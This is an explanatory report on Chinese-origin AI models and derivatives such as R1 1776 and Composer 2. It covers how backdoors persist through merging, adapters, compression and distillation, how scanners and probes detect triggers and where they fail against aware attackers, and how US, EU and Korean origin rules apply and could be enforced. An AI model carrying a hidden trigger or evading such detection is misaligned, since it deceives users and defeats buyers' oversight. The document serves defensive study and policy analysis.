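A merge that keeps half of a change in the weights may not keep half of the resulting behaviour. In TNG's merges of R1 with V3-0324, the habit of closing the reasoning section appeared fairly suddenly when R1's share passed about half. A backdoor with a similar threshold could vanish when the backdoored model's share is 40% and work almost every time at 60%. When Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the relevant change from GPT-2 Large's weights, its toxic outputs also fell sharply. Both experiments show that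 merging can switch a behaviour on or off, but neither involved a backdoor. Only testing a particular merged model with the trigger would show whether the backdoor still works.

Training a low-rank adapter leaves the base weights unchanged, so a backdoor in them remains intact. The adapter may counteract the backdoor, but removing the adapter restores the original behaviour.

Compression might also bring back a backdoor that fine-tuning had barely suppressed, much as political refusals came back in the 8-bit copy of Perplexity's Llama model. Rounding the weights could erase the small changes that suppress the backdoor. A developer who tests for a known backdoor should test the compressed copy that customers will use.

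### Distillation and subliminal learning

Distillation doesn't pass on weights, so a backdoor can reach the student only through the teacher's text. If the trigger is a string that nobody would type by chance, the prompts won't contain it and the teacher won't produce the backdoor's response, so the student ordinarily has nothing to copy.

A common trigger, such as a year or a political subject, is more worrying because some of the prompts may contain it by accident. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made a backdoor work over 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train R1's students. If the pattern held at that size, fewer than 100 bad answers might be enough, and a quick check of the data could easily miss them.

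Traits can also pass between models through text that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Broadly harmful behaviour was passed on in the same way. Filtering out mentions of the trait wouldn't help, because the text contains none.

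Cloud and colleagues saw this effect only when teacher and student had the same base model. Their partial explanation is that if both start from the same weights and the teacher has moved slightly away from them, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in roughly the same direction, whatever the text is about. But moving in roughly the same direction doesn't guarantee that the student acquires every part of the teacher's change, such as a backdoor.

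Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary. It also notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, which suggests it lies in the exact sequence of tokens and not in their meaning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adapters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts both. Its experiments varied the models' starting weights, training data, size and architecture, and showed that teacher and student did not need to share any of these. The effect also appeared without adapters.

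R1's Llama and Qwen students started from different weights than R1 did, so Cloud and colleagues' results suggest that a hidden trait of R1 would be unlikely to reach them through unrelated text. The newer result makes that less certain by showing that transfer between different models is possible, but it doesn't show that such transfer is common or strong. The risk is probably higher when a company uses one Qwen fine-tune to write training data for another fine-tune of the same Qwen base. Paraphrasing the data with an unrelated model might reduce that risk.

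The traits in the main experiments, such as a favourite animal, were simple, as Nature Asia notes in its account of the published paper, and they showed up in ordinary use. To acquire a backdoor, the student must also learn to connect a trigger with a response when neither appears in the text. R1's students are more likely to acquire unwanted behaviour from answers that openly contain it.

### Finding the backdoor first

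A developer who knew the trigger could train against it directly, as Perplexity did with censorship. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, tries to recover an unknown trigger from a model's weights. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples used to implant the backdoor.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens and looks for strings that recur in the outputs. Each string is a candidate trigger. The scanner then places each candidate before a few ordinary questions and scores it on three signs:

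- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, as if the model were processing it separately.
- The output becomes less random. A request for a poem can normally begin in many ways, but a trigger may force the same sentence every time.
- The model's normal answer becomes much less likely.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It often doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one may activate the backdoor. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

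Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. A false alarm would be easy to check, since the scanner reports a string that anyone can try.

The scanner also detected five of the six models that had a backdoor for writing insecure code. One of the triggers it recovered looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. These backdoors are harder to detect because the model's response varies with the task.

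The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as R1. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. A model might leak poisoned text less readily if it learned that text in its first training run. Their method looks mainly for fixed strings, but *Lethe* (2025) lists backdoors that respond to a topic or a writing style, and others that activate only when several separate triggers appear together. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* was the length of the input, so there was no string to recover.

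*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model reveals its backdoor in outputs generated without a prompt. The backdoor made the model fixate on Harry Potter, but only one of 512 outputs was related to that fixation. This suggests that some backdoors leak very little, although the test was not a full run of Microsoft's scanner, which varies its settings much more widely. The study's own method, which compares the model's activations with those of another model, made the one relevant output stand out. It also identified prompts on politically sensitive Chinese subjects as the most unusual group for Qwen2.5-7B. That is a useful check on a real hidden behaviour, although the testers had to include those subjects among their prompts.

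Another approach is to watch the model's activations while it works. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that such probes separated triggered from normal behaviour in deliberately backdoored models with an AUROC above 0.99. Some of the probes were built from general pairs of contrasting statements that didn't contain the trigger. A buyer can't use such a probe to learn in advance that a model has a backdoor, but its alarm could be used to stop the model when someone uses the trigger.

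Tests on deliberately planted backdoors may overstate how well these probes work. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers knew the trigger and could look for features that responded to it. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour, so suppressing them would not have disabled the backdoor.

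A probe can also measure the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model whose trigger made it change language. Probes that identify the language of a text kept classifying it as English through most of the later layers, even though the model was about to switch. The signal travelled in a part of the activations that those probes didn't measure.

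It may eventually be possible to find a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a statistic from the weights of small fine-tuned models (a few hundred million parameters) and recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. When Khilar simulated an attacker who knew about the test, the test failed in all 16 cases.

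For now, a clean scan is good evidence against a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger, but weak evidence against one from an attacker who expects the model to be scanned. A positive result would be much more informative. If someone found a working trigger in a Qwen base model, the tests of descent could identify which derivatives to check, and each check would need only the trigger.

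## What do origin rules say about derivatives?

American rules on Chinese AI usually depend on which company "developed" a model, but they don't specify how that word applies to a model made from another one. The developer is clear when one company trains a model from scratch. But DeepSeek and Perplexity both trained R1 1776, and Moonshot and Anysphere both trained Composer 2. It is often unclear whether the rules cover such models. The clearest answers were in a draft contract clause from March 2026, which the agency that wrote it replaced three months later.

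### DeepSeek in the 2026 defence act

Section 1532 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 bans DeepSeek's models from the Pentagon's systems. The ban, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". It also covers AI developed by High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or by any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake.

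Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of this AI from the department's systems and devices. Section 1532 also bars contractors from using it to perform contracts with the department, but not from using it in other work. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for purposes such as research, testing or mission-critical functions.

Congress did not define "developed by" or "successor". The commas suggest that "developed by" applies to the successor too, so a successor would be DeepSeek's own next model, not another company's fine-tune. The status of a fine-tune then depends on who developed it, which can be decided in at least three ways.

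If the developer is whoever first trained the weights, R1 1776 is DeepSeek's model and the ban covers it. R1-Distill-Llama-70B is then Meta's model and is not covered, although DeepSeek made it and published it under its own name. If the developer is whoever trained the weights last, the ban covers only R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The ban covers both models only if every company that trained the weights counts as a developer.

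The first reading is the least plausible, because it would exempt a model that DeepSeek released. Choosing between the other two is harder. The word "any" favours the broad reading, and so does the ban's purpose, if Congress was worried about hidden behaviour in the weights. But Congress spelled out High Flyer's ownership, funding and support in detail and could have added "or derived from". It seems fair to treat R1-Distill-Llama-70B as covered and R1 1776 as an open question.

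Some other derivatives are easier to classify. An 8-bit copy of R1 is still AI that DeepSeek developed, since rounding the weights is hardly development. TNG's R1T-Chimera is probably covered as well, because TNG only combined two DeepSeek models and trained nothing. The case for covering NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super is much weaker. It was trained partly on text generated by a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek trained none of its weights. A reading that covered every model trained on DeepSeek output would include many American models that Congress gave no sign of wanting to ban.

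### Other companies in China

Section 1532 treats Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers differently from DeepSeek. For them, Congress told the Secretary only to "consider" issuing guidance that would exclude their AI, and only where the Secretary finds a national security risk. Contractors must follow any such guidance too.

This part of the section applies to any "covered artificial intelligence company". A company that produces or provides AI is covered if it appears on either of two federal lists (a trade screening list and a list of companies linked to China's military), is domiciled in a covered nation such as China, or is subject to unmitigated foreign ownership, control or influence by such a nation.

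Summaries of the act often fail to distinguish the two parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1532 as a ban on systems from DeepSeek and High Flyer or from covered nations, as if both were equally forbidden. AGORA's short summary above the text contains a similar mistake. A contractor who read only these summaries would conclude that Congress had banned Qwen outright, but the section bans Qwen only if the Secretary issues guidance that covers it.

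It is uncertain whether the Secretary would exclude Moonshot's AI. If that happened, someone would still have to decide whether Moonshot "developed" a model such as Composer 2, which Anysphere trained further.

### Bans on the DeepSeek app

The same act contains a narrower rule for the intelligence agencies. Under Section 6604 (text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*), the Director of National Intelligence must write standards that require the removal of "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems. The standards must cover systems that contractors run for the agencies and include exceptions for research and national security.

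Here "successor" is not limited to DeepSeek's own products, so in principle another company's service could count. But model weights are not an application, so an agency that runs R1 on its own servers isn't using DeepSeek's app in the ordinary sense. This is even clearer for an agency that runs R1 1776. The Congressional Research Service describes the section as requiring the removal of "DeepSeek, or its successors", which omits the most limiting word, "application".

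Some state bans have the same limit. In early 2025 Texas and New York barred the DeepSeek app from government devices. Such a ban addresses the risk that an app sends users' data to China, which downloaded weights don't do by themselves. It doesn't specify what a state employee may do with an American product built on DeepSeek's weights.

### The No Adversarial AI Act

The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), a June bill introduced by Senators Scott of Florida and Peters, would cover all executive agencies, not just the Pentagon. A federal council would list "any artificial intelligence that is produced or developed by a foreign adversary" and update the list at least every 180 days. Agencies would then review the listed AI and consider removing it.

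The drafting leaves a gap even before derivatives come in. The bill defines a "foreign adversary" as a covered nation, which is a country. Companies based in such a country fall under a separate term, "foreign adversary entity". Read literally, the list would therefore contain AI developed by the Chinese state but not AI developed by Alibaba. The sponsors can hardly have meant that, since the agencies' duty to review applies to AI that a "covered foreign adversary entity" provides. (The bill never defines that phrase exactly as written, either.)

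The word "provided" creates a second gap. Perplexity provides R1 1776 and Anysphere provides Composer 2, and both companies are American. An agency could reasonably conclude that it had no duty to review either model, even if R1 and Kimi were both on the list.

An owner could also ask the council to remove a model from the list by certifying, with supporting information, that no foreign adversary produced or developed it. Perplexity could do this for R1 1776, and the council would have to decide what "developed" means because the text doesn't define it.

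The bill depends much more on who owns a company than on where its model came from. A company counts as a foreign adversary entity if Chinese persons or firms hold at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly. An American start-up with a 20% Chinese investor could therefore fall under the bill even if it trained its model from scratch, while a start-up that built its model on Qwen but has only American investors might not.

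The bill has not become law. Digital Policy Alert lists the House version as under deliberation since its introduction on June 25, 2025. That August, Representative Krishnamoorthi offered similar text in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), which uses the same phrase about AI that a foreign adversary produced or developed.

### GSA's ban on foreign components

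The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing contracts for much of the federal government, proposed a much broader rule. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on March 6, would have required contractors to use only "American AI Systems". It would have prohibited foreign systems, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

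This text is the easiest to apply to a derivative because it uses the word "components." Composer 2 contains weights that Moonshot trained, so it has a foreign component no matter how much training Anysphere added. The ban was not limited to China, so an American fine-tune of a model from Mistral, a French company, would also have failed. The law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* also interprets the ban as covering foreign open-source parts of a model.

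The draft was less clear about models made in America with foreign influence. It defined American systems as those "developed and produced in the United States", which adds little to the term itself. (Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says the draft had no definition.) Baker Botts, another law firm, gave the example of an American company's model with training data labelled in Kenya, open-source parts from laboratories around the world, chips made in Taiwan and servers in Virginia. The draft did not explain which of these would make the system foreign.

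GSA's draft distinguished a base model from its fine-tuned derivative when assigning ownership, but not when assigning nationality. The government would own any version of a model that a contractor fine-tuned specifically for it, while the contractor or its supplier would keep ownership of the base model.

### The June revision

Companies objected strongly, and on June 17 GSA published a new version that replaced the ban with a preference. Contractors would have to "maximize" their use of language models that meet three criteria, which Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, set out:

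- A company incorporated in the United States and subject to its laws develops, manages and operates the model.
- No foreign government can compel the disclosure of government data or of sensitive operational details. The developers and operators of the core model must not be under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government.
- Other foreign components, such as open-source parts or published research, are "incidental" and add no security risk or foreign control.

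A Chinese base model doesn't fit easily under the third criterion. Anysphere started from Kimi K2.5's weights, and it would be odd to call those incidental. They are more naturally part of the "core model", so the second criterion would apply. That criterion depends on government control rather than where a company is based. A domicile in China is enough for Section 1532's guidance, but under the June draft someone would have to decide whether Beijing directs, influences or controls Moonshot.

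Lawyers also disagreed about how binding the criteria were. Letson and colleagues say all three describe the models contractors should favour, so a contractor that had made enough effort to find a preferred model could still use another. Parker Poe (2026) says every model "must" have the protections against foreign compulsion, and on that reading the draft still banned some models.

The draft also divided suppliers into four roles, and a company that fine-tunes could fit two of them. Crowell & Moring explain that a "developer" designs, trains or makes available the foundational model, while an "integrator" adapts a model for a particular use. Anysphere might call itself the developer of Composer 2 because it trained the model extensively, but Moonshot made the foundational model available. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* explains that contractors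 would have to name the company in each role. If Anysphere is both developer and integrator, Moonshot's name might not appear.

The June draft exempted language models embedded in a common commercial product, such as a word processor, and those whose function is incidental to what the government is buying. Composer 2 is embedded in Cursor, a code editor. If a contracting officer considered Cursor a common commercial product, Composer 2's ancestry would be irrelevant.

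### Objections to the June draft

The most detailed objection on ancestry came from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. It argued that fine-tuning, distillation and relabelling give models a "hidden lineage" that ordinary documentation leaves out, and that tracing it could require forensic work on the weights. It also pointed out that the draft set no endpoint for that work, so contractors, officials and auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model.

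The objection about the endpoint seems right, especially for distillation. Inkling learned partly from Kimi K2.5, and Kimi K2 may have learned from GPT-4o. A contractor couldn't tell from the draft whether to stop tracing at the first of these steps, the second or neither. The objection is weaker for a model like Tenet, whose developer has announced which base it used.

The Alliance overstated the draft's effect when it said an American company's system would be ineligible if it was built on a foreign open-weight model. That is true only if the criteria are strict requirements and the original developer fails them. The Alliance proposed allowing open-weight models from any country as long as they met existing security and data-protection rules, which would remove ancestry from the clause.

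The group also asked GSA to exempt internal research. Contractors routinely compare their products with Chinese models in isolated tests, and it was unclear whether they could continue.

Others made narrower complaints. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the shift to screening foreign ownership by risk, but called the duties contractors would have to pass on to open-weight developers "unworkable". Someone who downloads Qwen, for example, usually has no contract with Alibaba that could include those duties. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

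GSA then issued a final version without waiting for formal rulemaking. It used a deviation, which lets an agency depart from the standard purchasing regulations (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, October 1). The final language included some changes that industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The clause took effect on October 19, and formal rulemaking is still to follow (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). Because GSA changed the wording after June, an answer based on the June criteria may not hold for a contract signed today.

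### Proposals from November 2026

On November 20 the two House chairmen who had investigated Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash called for a wider ban. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says their inquiry covered the models' origin, data and training, as well as possible unauthorised distillation. They made 12 recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny. One would keep "Chinese-developed" models out of federal systems and out of work on federal contracts, with waivers only in limited cases. Another would keep them out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want a standard for recording a model's provenance, an AI bill of materials, systematic testing of Chinese models and an American programme to build open-weight alternatives.

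The chairmen clearly have derivatives in mind. Their foreword compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. In the same foreword, the House Committee on Homeland Security warns that an adapted and renamed model is far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. The chairmen also treat Composer 2 as an example of an American company using a Chinese model. But "Chinese-developed" has the same weakness as the wording in section 1532. A provenance standard could supply the missing definition by specifying which relationships between models count.

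The Trump administration has considered a lighter measure. Reuters reported on November 18 that officials had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). The Treasury Department and the White House science office took part in the discussions. Three people described the plan to Reuters, which could not establish whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

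The reach of such a rule would depend on how it treated derivatives. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses "only a limited number of China-origin models", so it apparently counts its customised versions of Qwen as Chinese. On the same basis, Anysphere would presumably have to disclose Composer 2. It is less clear whether a bank whose programmers use Cursor would also have to post a notice, and whether it could know that it had to.

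Congress may also change the law through the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). AI and supply chains were among the main China-related subjects in the two versions (The Star, *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill*, 2026). A separate bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Publicising risks would not restrict anyone, so it needs a less exact definition of a Chinese model than a restriction would.

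### The EU's computing threshold

The European Union's AI Act contains no test of national origin, but it does have a test for when a derivative becomes someone else's responsibility. The Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider". Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the new version if

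C_mod > C_orig / 3

Here C_orig is the compute used to train the original model, and C_mod is the compute used to modify it. The new provider's duties, such as documenting the data used, cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate C_orig, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold.

R1 1776 falls far below the threshold. Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on about 40,000 examples. If each had 10,000 tokens, one pass would use 400 million tokens, or about 0.003% of the 14.8 trillion in the original pre-training run, so DeepSeek would remain the provider. R1-Distill-Llama-70B also falls well below the threshold, because its 800,000 samples are very little data compared with the trillions of tokens on which Meta trained Llama. Meta would therefore be the provider, although an American court would probably say that DeepSeek developed the model.

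By contrast, Cursor's figures put Anysphere's computing for Composer 2 at about three times Moonshot's, or nine times the threshold, which makes Anysphere the provider.

An American rule could borrow this test, which would give contractors a numerical threshold in place of an undefined word. But the threshold was designed for deciding who should write the documentation, so it would be a poor measure of whether anything from the original model remains. A company could exceed it through reinforcement learning alone and still have a model that is largely Moonshot's.

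### Five models under each rule

The table shows how each text applies to five models. "Yes" and "no" mark results that are reasonably clear from the wording. The guidance row assumes that the Secretary of Defense has excluded AI from the Chinese company concerned.

| Question | R1 1776 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Composer 2 | Harvey Tenet | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does section 1532's DeepSeek ban cover it? | Open | Yes | No | No | No |
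| Would guidance under section 1532 cover it? | Open | Yes | Open | Open | No |
| Does section 6604 cover it? | Open, probably no | Open, probably no | No | No | No |
| Would the No Adversarial AI Act cover it? | Open | Open | Open | Open | No |
| Did GSA's March draft bar it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Did GSA's June draft prefer it? | Open, probably no | No | Open | Open | Open, probably yes |
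| Who is the provider under the EU's test? | DeepSeek | Meta | Anysphere, on Cursor's figures | Open | Thinking Machines |

Every American text treats Composer 2 and Tenet the same way because both are American products built on Moonshot's weights. The DeepSeek ban covers neither. The EU's test could treat them differently, depending on how much computing Harvey used.

R1-Distill-Llama-70B is the clearest case under section 1532 and the June draft, because DeepSeek is not an American company and did the last round of training itself. The model was built on an American model, Llama, but that doesn't change the result under either. Its status is unclear under the No Adversarial AI Act only because the bill's wording mixes up countries and companies.

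Inkling is the only one of the five that no Chinese company trained, and neither part of section 1532 covers it. The March draft might have, depending on whether Inkling's borrowed DeepSeek design or its training text from Kimi K2.5 counted as an "AI component", which was never settled. Jenner & Block report that critics read the March ban as extending to open-source data and research. The June draft expressly allowed published research, so the design should be allowed, and text used for a small part of the training could plausibly count as incidental.

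Most of the unresolved results for the other models arise because the rules don't define which models count as a company's AI. Congress or GSA could define the term to include any model whose weights descend from weights the company trained. The DeepSeek ban would then cover R1 1776, and any rule that covers Moonshot would also cover Composer 2 and Tenet. The definition would exclude Inkling and any other model whose only link to a Chinese model is training on its text. But a model descended from Chinese weights would still count as Chinese after any amount of further training, so drafters who wanted an exception would have to choose a threshold, as the European Commission did.

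## Can origin rules be enforced?

Even with a clear definition of a Chinese model, someone enforcing an origin rule would still have to establish which products meet it, including products whose developers deny Chinese ancestry or don't know of it. The closest thing to a test of enforcement so far took place in South Korea, where a state contest for home-grown models led to two disputes over Chinese ancestry in January 2026, one about the facts and the other mostly about the rule.

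### How the contest defined "from scratch"

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT set up the contest to reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. It gives the chosen teams computing power and data, and eliminates some in stages. The five teams in the first round were LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user feedback for 25, according to Jie in The Investor.

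The call for proposals also required domestic development from design to pre-training, with no licensing problems involving other companies' models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that the ministry's guidance ruled out derivatives made by fine-tuning an overseas model. A renamed Qwen fine-tune would clearly fail, but it was less clear whether a Korean language model with a foreign part attached would pass. Shortly before the first decision, the ministry said it had set no specific criteria for "from scratch".

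### The accusation against Upstage

On January 1, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. He cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' layer-normalization parameters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

Layer normalization keeps a model's activations within a steady range. After rescaling them, the model multiplies each channel by a learned number, γ, which starts at 1. Both models have 4,096 channels, so each normalization step has a list of 4,096 γ values. Ko compared the two models' lists by cosine similarity.

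That measure is misleading here because the γ values are mostly positive. The entries of an ordinary weight matrix are a mixture of positive and negative numbers, so unrelated matrices score near 0. Two lists of positive numbers can score high whatever their patterns. Take (0.8, 1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0, 0.8). One rises where the other falls, yet their cosine similarity is 2.92/3.08, or 0.95. For two long, unrelated lists it is about

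1 / √((1 + v₁²)(1 + v₂²))

where v₁ and v₂ are each list's standard deviation divided by its average. If both are 0.2, the result is 0.96, close to the figure in Ko's accusation.

The Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first, so only the pattern counts. Sionic AI used it in a later reanalysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, and revised its conclusion. The correlation between Solar Open and GLM averaged 0.013 for layers with the same number and 0.011 for layers with different numbers. INTELLECT-3, an acknowledged fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, had a correlation of about 1.0 with its parent. Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently, had cosine similarities of about 0.99 with both Solar Open and GLM, but correlations of only 0.01–0.02. The original accusation had lacked this kind of baseline.

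### How Upstage answered

Upstage responded on January 2 with a public session for about 70 people from industry and government, which it also streamed online, Digital Today reported. Upstage's arguments varied in quality.

Chief executive Kim Sung-hoon pointed out that the parameters in question make up about 0.0004% of the model. This is correct, because two normalization steps in each of 47 layers, with 4,096 numbers per step, give about 385,000 parameters out of 100 billion. He also argued that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models, but that doesn't follow, because Ko's figure came from the normalization parameters alone.

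Upstage also compared the tokenizers. Solar Open shares about 80,000 of its 196,000 vocabulary entries (41%) with the other model, which is 53% of that model's vocabulary of about 150,000. Kim said that tokenizers of the same family usually share over 70%. The overlap shows that Upstage did not copy the whole tokenizer. It is weak evidence about the weights, because a developer can give a derived model a new tokenizer, as Zhang did with a small Qwen model.

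The best evidence was the training logs and checkpoints that Upstage disclosed. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. If training began from random weights, the earliest checkpoints should perform very badly, whereas those of a GLM fine-tune would perform well from the start. The earliest checkpoints should also show no relation to GLM, and later ones should lead step by step to the published model.

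By then Ko had deleted the report and made a narrower claim, that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code (The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*). Upstage replied that the major developers don't publish their training code. But it acknowledged using parts of an open-source codebase in the code that runs the finished model, and corrected the licence notice. As with Huawei's Qwen copyright line, shared code doesn't establish that the models share weights. On January 3 Ko apologised for going public before checking further.

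The near-zero correlation rules out an ordinary fine-tune but not a disguised one, since reordering the channels would also destroy the correlation. Sionic AI itself recommends stronger tests, such as HuRef and *REEF*. Still, the evidence and the training record together make it reasonable to conclude that Upstage trained Solar Open itself. The ministry let Upstage through after checking its technical report. The ministry's experts judged that complaints about how Upstage and SK Telecom had cited their references concerned an ethical shortcoming, according to the briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026).

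### Naver's borrowed encoder

Naver Cloud openly said that it had used a vision encoder from Alibaba. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that a language model can process. Naver compared it to an optic nerve, with the language model as the brain, and said it could substitute an encoder of its own. Critics replied that the encoder also decides which parts of an image matter, which is part of the brain's work. (Several Korean reports name the source as "Qwen 2.4", but Naver's technical report cites Qwen2.5-VL.)

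On January 15 the ministry eliminated Naver, though The Asia Business Daily reported that only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone. The ministry said a team had to initialise its model's weights and train them itself. It said external encoders are common in development, but that Naver, according to its technical report, had used the weights of its video and audio encoders "as-is", in a frozen state.

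Naver's published reports only partly support that account. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a vision encoder that "remains unfrozen throughout training" so that it could learn Korean landmarks and script. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), which covers a smaller model that also handles sound, reports that Naver also trained the vision encoder further but kept the pretrained audio encoder frozen. The ministry may have applied a description of the audio encoder to both encoders, or Naver may have submitted a different report from the ones it published.

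The difference matters because officials described the requirement in two ways. Under one version, a team could not use weights without updating them. Under the other, it had to reset open-source weights and retrain them on its own data. If the published report is right, Naver's vision encoder meets the first version but not the second. A comparison with Alibaba's file could show which account is right, since frozen weights would match exactly and retrained ones would not. The high similarity scores that started the controversy are consistent with either account.

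Naver later told the ministry that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed one was a small part of the model, but the evaluation had already finished. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, questioned the requirement itself. He argued that sovereignty depends on the right and ability to modify a model and run it independently, which doesn't require training it from scratch. That is a good reply to fears of losing access, since Naver already had the encoder, but not to fears of hidden behaviour in the weights.

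The ministry promised to grade entries in the next round by how much of the training a team had done itself. Digital Today reported that teams had started building while the detailed criteria were unpublished. Kim (2026) reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation* that the ministry said in August it had agreed the criteria with the four teams. Naver did not reapply, but by June it had built its own vision encoder, which it describes in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

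The contest was an easy place to enforce origin rules. The ministry had five entrants to check, all of whom wanted its support and so had reason to open their records. Solar Open's weights were public, and Naver admitted what it had borrowed. An American agency may have to check hundreds of suppliers, some with private weights and some with a reason not to disclose what they borrowed.

### Supplier certification

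The cheapest way to enforce an origin rule is to require a signed statement from the supplier. The statement is not evidence of the model's ancestry, but a false one can create liability under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a supplier that avoids asking where its model came from can still be liable.

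The Act also lets private people sue on the government's behalf and generally keep 15–30% of the money recovered. That gives a supplier's engineers a reason to come forward, and they usually know which model they started from, which is better information than any outside test can provide. At Anysphere, for example, the internal name for Composer 2 included the name of its base model.

Certification works less well when the statement is vague. If a supplier certifies that no Chinese company "developed" its model, a court must decide what that means for a fine-tune. In a 2023 case against the supermarket company SuperValu, the Supreme Court held that liability depends on what a company actually believed, not on a reading that its lawyers find later. A supplier that sincerely believed its own training had made it the developer would therefore have a defence. So would one that asked its reseller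 reasonable questions and received a false answer. The government would also have to show that the false statement mattered to its decision to pay, and work out what it lost on a product that otherwise worked.

### Bills of materials and signatures

An AI bill of materials puts the supplier's statement in a form that software can search. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. Both can list models and datasets as components and record that one component descends from another. If someone found a backdoor in a Qwen base model, an agency with complete lists could identify the affected products in minutes.

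Checking a list's format does not show whether the list is complete. A list for Composer 2 could name Kimi K2.5 as an ancestor, or it could name only Composer 2 and Anysphere, and both versions could pass the check.

Cryptographic signing solves a different problem, which is tampering between the publisher and the buyer's servers. The publisher runs the model's files through a hash function, which turns them into a short string that changes if even one weight changes. The publisher then signs the string with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files are the ones the key's owner signed.

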